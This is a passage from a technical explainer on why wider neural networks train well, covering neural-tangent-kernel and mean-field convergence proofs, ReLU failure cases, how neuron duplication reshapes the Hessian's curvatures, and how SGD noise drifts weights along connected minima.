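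Safran and colleagues explain the benefit of a few extra neurons by how those neurons change the worse minima, so their explanation does not depend on connected solutions. One extra neuron does connect the global minima in this problem, but they proved that it also removes the convexity of the loss around them.

### Convergence proofs for very wide networks

For much wider networks, mathematicians have proved that gradient descent reaches zero loss. One approach, due to Jacot and colleagues and to Du and colleagues in 2018, uses the neural tangent kernel. This is a matrix K with one row and one column per training example. Its entry for examples i and j is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on those two examples, taken with respect to all the weights. If e is the list of the network's errors and the loss is half the sum of their squares, gradient flow changes the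 errors at the rate

de/dt = −K e.

If every eigenvalue of K stays above a positive number c, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2ct). Width makes this possible because, in a very wide network with random initial weights, K starts close to a fixed matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive, and it hardly changes during training. K hardly changes because the change in the network's output is spread over so many neurons that each weight needs to change only slightly.

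The solution that gradient descent finds in this way lies close to its starting point, so it doesn't matter whether that solution is connected to others. However, the proof cannot cover the students of width 45. They have 135 weights and 1,681 training examples, so K has at most 135 non-zero eigenvalues. Safran and colleagues add that kernel methods can't explain the benefit of a few extra neurons. With these methods, learning even a single ReLU neuron can require a width exponential in the number of inputs.

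This regime also depends on large initial weights. Its drawback is that the input weights barely change, so the network does not learn features suited to the data and may do poorly on new inputs (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024, *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*).

Chizat and Bach's proof, also from 2018, uses smaller initial weights, which shrink as 1/√m when the width m grows. Individual neurons then move a long way during training. In the limit of infinite width, the network becomes a distribution of neurons, a description that Shevchenko and Mondelli also use to prove dropout stability. The proof assumes that the neurons point in every direction at the start, and it shows that they still cover every direction throughout training. Whenever the loss is above its minimum, growing a neuron in some direction would lower it, and the network already has neurons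 pointing in that direction.

In the three-point example, a network that computes only the best single neuron can improve by growing a neuron with input weight 3 and a negative output weight, but if all its neurons have input weight 0.56, it has no such neuron to grow. This is a plausible reason why 45 neurons succeed more often than five, since a larger random set is more likely to include neurons in useful directions. The proof holds only for infinite width, so it doesn't establish this explanation.

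### Wide networks that fail to fit three points

Chizat and Bach's result requires a differentiable activation, so it doesn't cover ReLU. Wojtowytsch extended it to ReLU in 2020, but only for infinitely many data points. Boursier and Flammarion show that these conditions matter by constructing small datasets on which ReLU networks of every width fail to reach a solution.

One such dataset has the inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with the targets 1, 0.1 and 1. Two neurons with biases fit it, up to rounding:

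f(x) = max(0, 0.05 − 1.056x) + max(0, 0.05 + 1.056x).

If the initial weights are small enough, gradient flow instead ends at a network that outputs 0.7 at all three inputs, with a mean squared error of 0.18. This is the best straight-line fit to the data. Training goes through three phases:

1. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is almost zero, and neurons rotate much faster than they grow. Every neuron with a positive output weight that is active on at least one example turns towards the average of the inputs weighted by their targets. Here that direction corresponds to a constant function, which is active on all three examples. Neurons with negative output weights shrink.
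2. The aligned neurons grow together and behave like a single neuron, which approaches the best straight-line fit.
3. No neuron can now lower the loss by growing. All the active neurons with positive output weights point in the same direction, and a neuron with a negative output weight would only raise the loss.

How small the initialization must be for gradient flow to fail depends on the data but not on the width, so extra neurons don't help, even in the limit of infinite width. Early alignment removes the variety of neuron directions that Chizat and Bach's proof relies on. Gradient flow fails on this dataset even at widths of six or more, where Nguyen's theorem for ReLU networks implies that every sublevel set is connected.

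The example assumes that no neuron's output weight starts smaller than the length of its input weight vector, which prevents output weights from changing sign. Without this assumption, training fits these three points. But Boursier and Flammarion found another dataset on which training failed even without the assumption. Fitting that dataset requires eight neurons, and the trained network behaved like one with five. They point out that the failed solutions are simple and so may still predict well on new inputs.

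### Reaching the minimum with weight decay

Weight decay makes the goal of training harder to reach, because the network must fit the data with nearly the smallest possible weights. Boursier and colleagues studied how wide a two-layer ReLU network must be to do this. They divided the weight space into activation regions, within which each neuron is active on a fixed set of training examples and each output weight has a fixed sign.

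One proof shows that, with n examples and d inputs, almost every activation region contains a global minimum and no local minimum with higher loss once the width is somewhat larger than the smaller of nᵈ and 2ⁿ. The proof uses the fact that some global minimum needs at most n + 1 active neurons. A region has this property if enough neurons in it have the same activation patterns as those n + 1. Picking a region at random amounts to drawing a pattern for each neuron, so the network must be wide enough for all the needed patterns to appear by chance.

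Ten examples in three dimensions have up to 184 activation patterns, counting the sign of the output weight. In experiments, nearly all regions contained a global minimum once the width exceeded the number of patterns, and few did at smaller widths. Karhadkar and colleagues showed in 2024 that, without weight decay, a width of order n/d is enough to make regions with bad local minima rare, where n is the number of examples and d is their dimension.

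These results count regions even though some are much larger than others, so they have the same weakness as the comparison of G and T. Boursier and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the experiment with Gaussian initial weights, which fall into large regions more often. They obtained similar results, although a smaller width appeared to be enough for some kinds of data.

For examples with mutually perpendicular inputs, they proved that a network can reach a global minimum only if it starts with one neuron that is active on every example with a positive target and another that is active on every example with a negative target. This is because no neuron changes which examples it is active on during training. With 100 examples, half of them with positive targets, a random neuron is active on all 50 of those with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. Even a network with a million neurons therefore reaches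 a global minimum with probability below one in a billion. This holds for any size of initial weights, as long as their directions are random and the weight decay is not too strong.

Kim and colleagues proved that at width 101 or more, there is a path to a global minimum along which the penalised loss never rises. Gradient flow almost never follows such a path, even at 10,000 times that width. Gradient flow can still fit the data, because doing so takes far fewer neurons than fitting it with the smallest possible weights.

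For other data, the size of the initial weights does matter. Boursier and colleagues constructed a family of datasets on which small initial weights lead to a solution equivalent to a single neuron. This solution fits the data almost exactly, but it is not a global minimum of the penalised loss at any width above one. At width m, the probability of this outcome is at least 1 − (3/4)ᵐ, so it approaches 1 as the network widens.

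They trained networks of width 100 on such data with five inputs. With large initial weights, the network fitted the data after about 1,000 passes through the training set, while its neurons still pointed in many directions. It moved towards the solution with the smallest weights only after about ten million passes. With small initial weights, the neurons concentrated on a few directions within the first 1,000 passes, and the final weights were larger.

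Boursier and colleagues think the width their theorem requires is unrealistic in practice. They suspect that narrower networks end up with weights only slightly larger than the minimum and still predict well, but they have not proved how much larger the weights can be.

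## How curvature and noise act near the connected solutions

Near a solution, training speed depends on the shape of the loss, and extra neurons change that shape even when they don't change the function the network computes. In a direction with curvature λ, the loss at distance x from the bottom is about ½λx², and a gradient step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If η exceeds 2/λ, each step overshoots the bottom and ends farther away than it started. The direction with the largest curvature therefore limits the step size for every other direction. The condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest non-zero one, roughly determines how many steps gradient descent needs.

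With curvatures of 10 and 0.1, for example, the step size must stay below 0.2. At 0.19, the distance to the minimum along the flat direction shrinks by only 1.9% per step and takes about 36 steps to halve. If both curvatures were 1, a single step of size 1 would reach the minimum.

According to *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), gradient descent follows the path of gradient flow until the largest curvature reaches 2/η, where η is the step size, and then departs from it. For shallow linear networks, *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) shows that the largest curvature determines the stability limit, while the best step size for long training depends on both ends of the spectrum.

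### How duplicating a neuron changes the Hessian

Sareen and colleagues worked out what happens to the curvatures when a neuron with input weight w and output weight a becomes two copies, with output weights αa and (1 − α)a. A small change to the first copy's input weight now has only α times its former effect, because a smaller output weight multiplies it. A change to either copy's output weight has the same effect as a change to a. To first order, changes in the four new weights therefore act on the function like these changes in the old ones:

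- change in w = α × (change in w₁) + (1 − α) × (change in w₂)
- change in a = (change in a₁) + (change in a₂)

If the matrix B represents these two rules, the wider network's Hessian at a zero-loss solution is H′ = BᵀHB, where H is the original Hessian. For any matrices X and Y of suitable shapes, XY and YX have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Setting X = Bᵀ and Y = HB shows that the non-zero eigenvalues of H′ are those of HBBᵀ. The matrix K = BBᵀ is diagonal, with entry α² + (1 − α)² for the input weight and 2 for the output weight.

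Duplication therefore gives the same curvatures as rescaling each weight of the original network separately. This rescaling is called diagonal preconditioning, and Adam's per-weight step sizes are a version of it.

The wider network has two more weights than the original and two more zero eigenvalues. One comes from shifting output weight between the copies, which never changes the function. The other comes from moving the two input weights in opposite directions so that their first-order effects cancel. The loss rises along this second direction only as the fourth power of the distance. When Sareen and colleagues trained a width-three student of a width-two teacher to zero loss, the measured eigenvalues matched the predictions to within 0.2%, and there were two extra flat directions.

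### The sum and the product of the curvatures

For an even split into m copies, each output-weight curvature counts m times and each input-weight curvature counts 1/m times. The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, becomes

Tr(H′) = (curvatures of all other weights) + m × (output-weight curvatures) + (1/m) × (input-weight curvatures).

Suppose the neuron's input weight has curvature 9, its output weight has curvature 1, and the two do not interact:

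| Copies | Input-weight curvature | Output-weight curvature | Sum | Product | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 4 | 6.25 | 9 | 1.78 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The product of the two curvatures stays the same because the factors m and 1/m cancel. Their sum is smallest at m = √(9/1) = 3, where the two curvatures are equal. The condition number depends on only two eigenvalues, so Sareen and colleagues also use the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of all the non-zero eigenvalues. This ratio falls from 1.67 for the original neuron to 1.08 for two copies and 1 for three.

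Uneven splits do worse. If one copy takes 90% of the output weight, the curvatures are 7.38 and 2, with a sum of 9.38 and a product of 14.76. The width-three student's split after training, 6.62 to 3.38, gives a product about 10% higher than an even split does.

Interaction between the weights also limits the benefit. If the mixed second derivative in the example is 2 instead of 0, the original eigenvalues are 9.47 and 0.53, and the condition number is 17.9. Three copies reduce it only to 5, because an even split leaves the mixed term unchanged. Rescaling therefore works best when each steep direction involves only a few weights. Sareen and colleagues found that steep directions involve fewer weights than random directions do in a CNN (an image network that applies the same small filters across the picture) and two small transformers.

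Duplicating a neuron can also increase the sum of curvatures. In the three-point sigmoid example, the neuron 2σ(x) has an input-weight curvature of 0.22 and an output-weight curvature of 1.04, and splitting it in two raises the trace of the whole network from 2.70 to 3.63. The input-weight curvature grows with the square of the output weight, so it would be 3.53 for a neuron 8σ(x). Splitting that neuron would lower its own total from 4.57 to 3.85. A ReLU neuron can also be split by dividing the input weights between the copies while each keeps the full output weight. In that case, the total input-weight curvature grows.

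The product stays fixed only if the neuron has as many input weights as output weights, a condition that appears in the proof but not in the theorem's main statement. For a neuron with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, splitting it evenly in two divides the product by 2⁷⁷⁴. The theorem also assumes that the original network has no flat directions.

### The chance of starting near a minimum

The product matters because it measures the room around a solution. The region where the loss is below a small value ε is roughly an ellipsoid, and its volume is proportional to one over the square root of the product of the curvatures. Sareen and colleagues use this to estimate Pₙ, the probability that a network of width n already has a loss below ε at its random starting point. For one added neuron they derive

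Pₙ₊₁ / Pₙ ≥ 0.156 × A × (n + 1)² × ((n + 1)/n)ⁿ × (ε/C)^(1/4).

A is the sum of the absolute values of the solution's output weights, and C bounds how fast the loss grows along the fourth-power direction. The ratio grows with n partly because a wider layer has n + 1 times as many orderings and partly because wider networks start with smaller weights, which packs the starting points more densely. The ratio depends on A because splitting a neuron produces a line segment of solutions whose length is proportional to the neuron's output weight. The last factor is the width of the low-loss region in the fourth-power direction, which shrinks to zero as ε does.

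The derivation makes several restrictive assumptions:

- The network has one input and one output. Sareen and colleagues expect larger cases to follow the same template.
- The original network has no flat directions, so it must have the minimal width. The bound covers the first spare neuron and says nothing about a step from width 44 to 45 with a four-neuron teacher. A larger n means a task that needs more neurons, not a network with more spare ones.
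- All weights of the solution lie within the range of starting weights, which is ±1/√(n + 1). At width three this is ±0.58, but the sigmoid example has a weight of 3, and one of their own teachers has output weights of 10 and 8.
- ε is so small that the regions around different copies of the solution do not overlap.

For n = 10 and the largest output weights that the third condition allows, the bound is about 147 × (ε/C)^(1/4). This is about 1.5 when ε/C = 10⁻⁸ and 0.15 when ε/C = 10⁻¹², so the bound no longer guarantees any increase when ε is very small.

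The probabilities are also tiny. If the 20 curvatures of the ten-neuron solution multiply to 1 and ε is 10⁻⁸, the formula for Pₙ gives about 10⁻⁶⁸, so increasing it by half makes no practical difference. Training succeeds because descent carries the weights to a solution from far away, and the bound does not measure how large a region of starting weights leads to each solution.

### Curvature in wider trained networks

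Sareen and colleagues trained networks of several widths and measured the Hessian after training to see whether better curvature appears in practice. The fully connected networks (MLPs) had one to three hidden layers.

| Network | Task | Student widths |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | Match a random teacher of width 8 to 64 | 1 to 16 times the teacher's |
| CNN | Match a 32-channel teacher trained on CIFAR-10 | 32 to 256 channels |
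| Transformer with four layers | Match a teacher of model dimension 32 trained on *Alice in Wonderland* | 32 to 128 |
| MLP | Predict California house prices from 200 examples | 16 to 128 |
| CNN | Predict CIFAR-10 labels | 32 to 256 channels |

In the MLP students, the largest eigenvalue, the condition number and the ratio of the means all fell steadily with width, and training took fewer steps. This held for ReLU and sigmoid, for SGD and Adam, and at every depth. The CNN and transformer students showed the same trends, although the transformer's training speed was measured by how steeply the loss fell late in training. Conditioning also improved with width in the last two rows, where there was no teacher.

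These trends agree with the theory but do not show that duplication causes them. Nobody checked that the larger students lay near an expansion manifold. Training of the CIFAR-10 networks stopped at a cross-entropy of 0.4, where H′ = BᵀHB no longer holds exactly. Sareen and colleagues computed only the 100 largest eigenvalues of each Hessian, or 50 for the transformer. A width-eight network with eight inputs and eight outputs has 128 weights besides any biases, so 100 eigenvalues are most of its spectrum, but they are only about a tenth of the spectrum at width 64. Leaving out the small eigenvalues could make wide networks look better conditioned than they are.

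Other measurements of the largest eigenvalue give a different result. The MLPs used the maximal update parametrization (μP), which scales initial weights and learning rates with width so that layers keep learning at the same pace. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments the largest eigenvalue under μP did not vary with width. *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves* (2026) attributes this finding to Noci and colleagues (2024) and says it was made at the edge of stability, where the largest eigenvalue hovers near 2/η for step size η. Networks trained there with the same step size would have the same largest eigenvalue whatever their width, so the results may differ because the groups measured at different stages of training.

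Sareen and colleagues acknowledge their theory does not prove that training selects the better-conditioned minima. Their one piece of evidence on this is that, among 50 students of the same teacher, the average student was nearly as well conditioned as the best one.

### Movement after descent stops

The gradient is zero at every global minimum, so gradient descent with small steps stops at the first one it reaches. This is why the width-three student stayed at its uneven split, even though an even split computes the same function with less curvature.

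Large steps can keep the weights moving along the minima even without noise. Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022) proved this in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* for two variants of gradient descent, one that divides each step by the length of the gradient and one that descends on the square root of the loss. The weights bounce across the valley, and the bounces push them towards places where the largest curvature is smaller.

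With ordinary small steps, only noise can cause further movement, and that noise can vanish. If a network fits every training example with zero squared error, the gradient is zero on each example, so every batch gives a zero gradient. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, list such points among the sets that trap SGD permanently. Noise therefore acts while the loss is still slightly positive, or when the network cannot fit all the data. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue that the second case applies to large language models, because their training text far exceeds what they could memorise.

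### Why noise favours flat stretches

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain the effect of noise with a valley in two dimensions,

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x².

The floor of the valley is the line x = 0, where the loss is zero for every y. The function g(y) is the curvature across the valley, which can vary with y. Without noise, a point on the floor stays where it is.

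Noise of strength T keeps pushing the point off the floor, and the average of x² settles at T/g(y). Off the floor, the loss has slope ½g′(y)x² in the y direction, which pushes the point towards smaller g. Averaged over the noise, this slope is ½T·g′(y)/g(y), so the point moves along the floor as if the floor had height ½T ln g(y), where g(y) is the curvature.

Di Carlo and colleagues write this effective potential as T ln g(y). That is twice the value that follows from their V, but the factor of two changes the strength of the push and not its direction. Physicists call this an entropic force because it comes from the amount of room around the floor rather than from the loss itself. The force disappears when T is zero. In SGD, T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

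A single steep direction exerts only a mild force. If the curvature across the valley is four times larger at one place than at another, the point spends half as much time there. But a network has many steep directions, and their effects multiply. If 100 of them had four times the curvature, the time spent in the steeper place would fall by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A modest rise in curvature can therefore act as a barrier in a large network even where the loss is flat along the valley.

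The form of the potential depends on the noise. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, derived it for very small learning rates. With noise of equal strength in all directions, the drift lowers the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero curvatures, as in the valley above, while the weights also wander randomly along the floor. With label noise, which adds a new random error to the target at each step, the drift lowers the trace instead. Motion across the valley settles within about 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate, but the drift along it takes about 1/η² steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, these are about 100 and 10,000 steps.

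Ordinary batch noise, like label noise, is stronger in steep directions. Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks*, proved that noise with this property reduces the Hessian's trace on average, at a rate proportional to the square of the learning rate and, for small batches, inversely proportional to the batch size. The drift stops when each batch contains the full dataset. But *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022) describes a toy model with equal noise in all directions, where the weights wander back and forth along the minima without steadily moving toward flatter ones.

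The trace and the product of the curvatures are both lowest when the copies of a duplicated neuron have equal output weights, so either kind of noise should push the copies towards that even split. Li and colleagues' theorem does not establish this, because it requires positive curvature in every direction that leaves the set of minima. With plentiful data, duplicated neurons violate that condition, because the loss rises only as the fourth power of distance along one of these directions, so its curvature there is zero.

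Chen and colleagues reach a related conclusion by a different argument. Two neurons with the same input weights and the same output weights receive the same update from every batch, so SGD can never separate them. When their weights are almost the same, the noise in the gap between them is proportional to the gap. Suppose each step multiplies the gap by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average gap stays the same, but a typical run multiplies it by √0.75, or about 0.87, per step. Strong noise can therefore pull neurons together even where the loss falls slightly as they separate, so SGD can settle at a saddle point.

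Noise also favours some rescaled versions of a ReLU neuron over others. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) shows that finite steps and batch noise act like an extra loss term proportional to the average squared length of the batch gradient. For a neuron with one input, the gradient for w is proportional to a and the gradient for a is proportional to w, so the term is proportional to w² + a². Like weight decay, it therefore favours the balanced neuron in each family of rescaled neurons. But swapping neurons leaves the term unchanged, so noise does not favour any reordering of a solution over another.

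### Curvature along low-loss paths

Di Carlo and colleagues tested the entropic picture on Wide ResNet-16-4, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They joined pairs of trained networks with the chain method of Draxler and colleagues and measured the curvature along each path. The loss was often lower in the interior than at the endpoints, but the curvature, measured by either the trace or the largest eigenvalue, rose sharply away from the endpoints. The whole leading part of the spectrum shifted upwards on the path where they estimated it.

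They then started networks at points on a path and continued training with plain SGD. SGD drifts off the path, so they moved the weights back to its nearest point after every 15 steps. Moving them back after every step would have removed the push, which arises from perturbations that build up over several steps.

The networks drifted back to the nearer endpoint, and those that started farther from it took longer. The drift was faster with smaller batches and, at equal values of steps times learning rate, with larger learning rates, as expected if noise causes it. Near the endpoint, the networks kept drifting even where the loss rose slightly. The effect was stronger with Adam and SGD with momentum than with plain SGD.

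The experiment shows a force along the chosen path, but another path with equally low loss might stay flat throughout. The endpoints come from noisy training, which by this theory favours flat places, while the path was chosen only for low loss. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their search methods bias the paths they study, but reply that they saw a similar rise in curvature on straight lines between networks that had shared the early part of training, which required no search.

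In those straight-line experiments, two copies of a ResNet-20 shared their first k epochs (passes through the data) of training, then continued training with different data orders. As k increased, the rise in loss along the line between them soon disappeared, but the rise in curvature persisted to larger k. A ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 behaved the same way.

### Connected solutions as one basin

With one spare neuron, the two neurons of 2σ(x) − σ(3x) can be exchanged at zero loss, but the curvature rises along the seven-move path. The trace of the Hessian on the three training points is 2.87 at both ends and 4.13 in the middle, where the idle neuron has input weight 3. It is higher there because the loss curves more sharply in an idle neuron's output weight when the neuron responds more strongly to the data. Under label noise, the idle neuron would tend to move back towards input weights at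 which it responds less.

Whether connected solutions behave as a single basin therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the loss. Gradient descent with small steps stays at whichever solution it reaches. With noise, the weights can move along flat stretches of the set but are very unlikely to cross sharp ones, though Di Carlo and colleagues stress that such crossings remain possible.

SGD does move some distance through the connected solutions. Wei and Schwab saved many snapshots of a ResNet and a VGG network during training on CIFAR-10, then ran gradient descent without noise from each snapshot to find the minimum below it. After the first few epochs, the training loss stayed near zero along the straight lines between successive minima, while the loss on held-out images varied. The networks were therefore moving through connected solutions that differed in how well they generalized.

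Most of the choice between distant solutions seems to happen earlier. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on MNIST and, from many checkpoints, continued with noiseless gradient descent to see which solution each checkpoint led to. They compared solutions by which test images each one misclassified, since this doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. Early checkpoints led to different solutions. Later ones led to progressively flatter solutions, until a point after which all checkpoints led to nearly the same one. Smaller batches and larger learning rates delayed this freezing. In most settings, it happened no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly.

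A connection among the global minima thus appears too late to affect which region training ends in, though it may still allow some improvement within that region. The connection matters least between reorderings of the same solution, because they have identical curvatures and make identical predictions. Methods that average the weights of several trained networks are different because they jump between regions instead of moving continuously. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that an averaged network may be at a point that SGD would be very unlikely to reach by moving along the valley floor.
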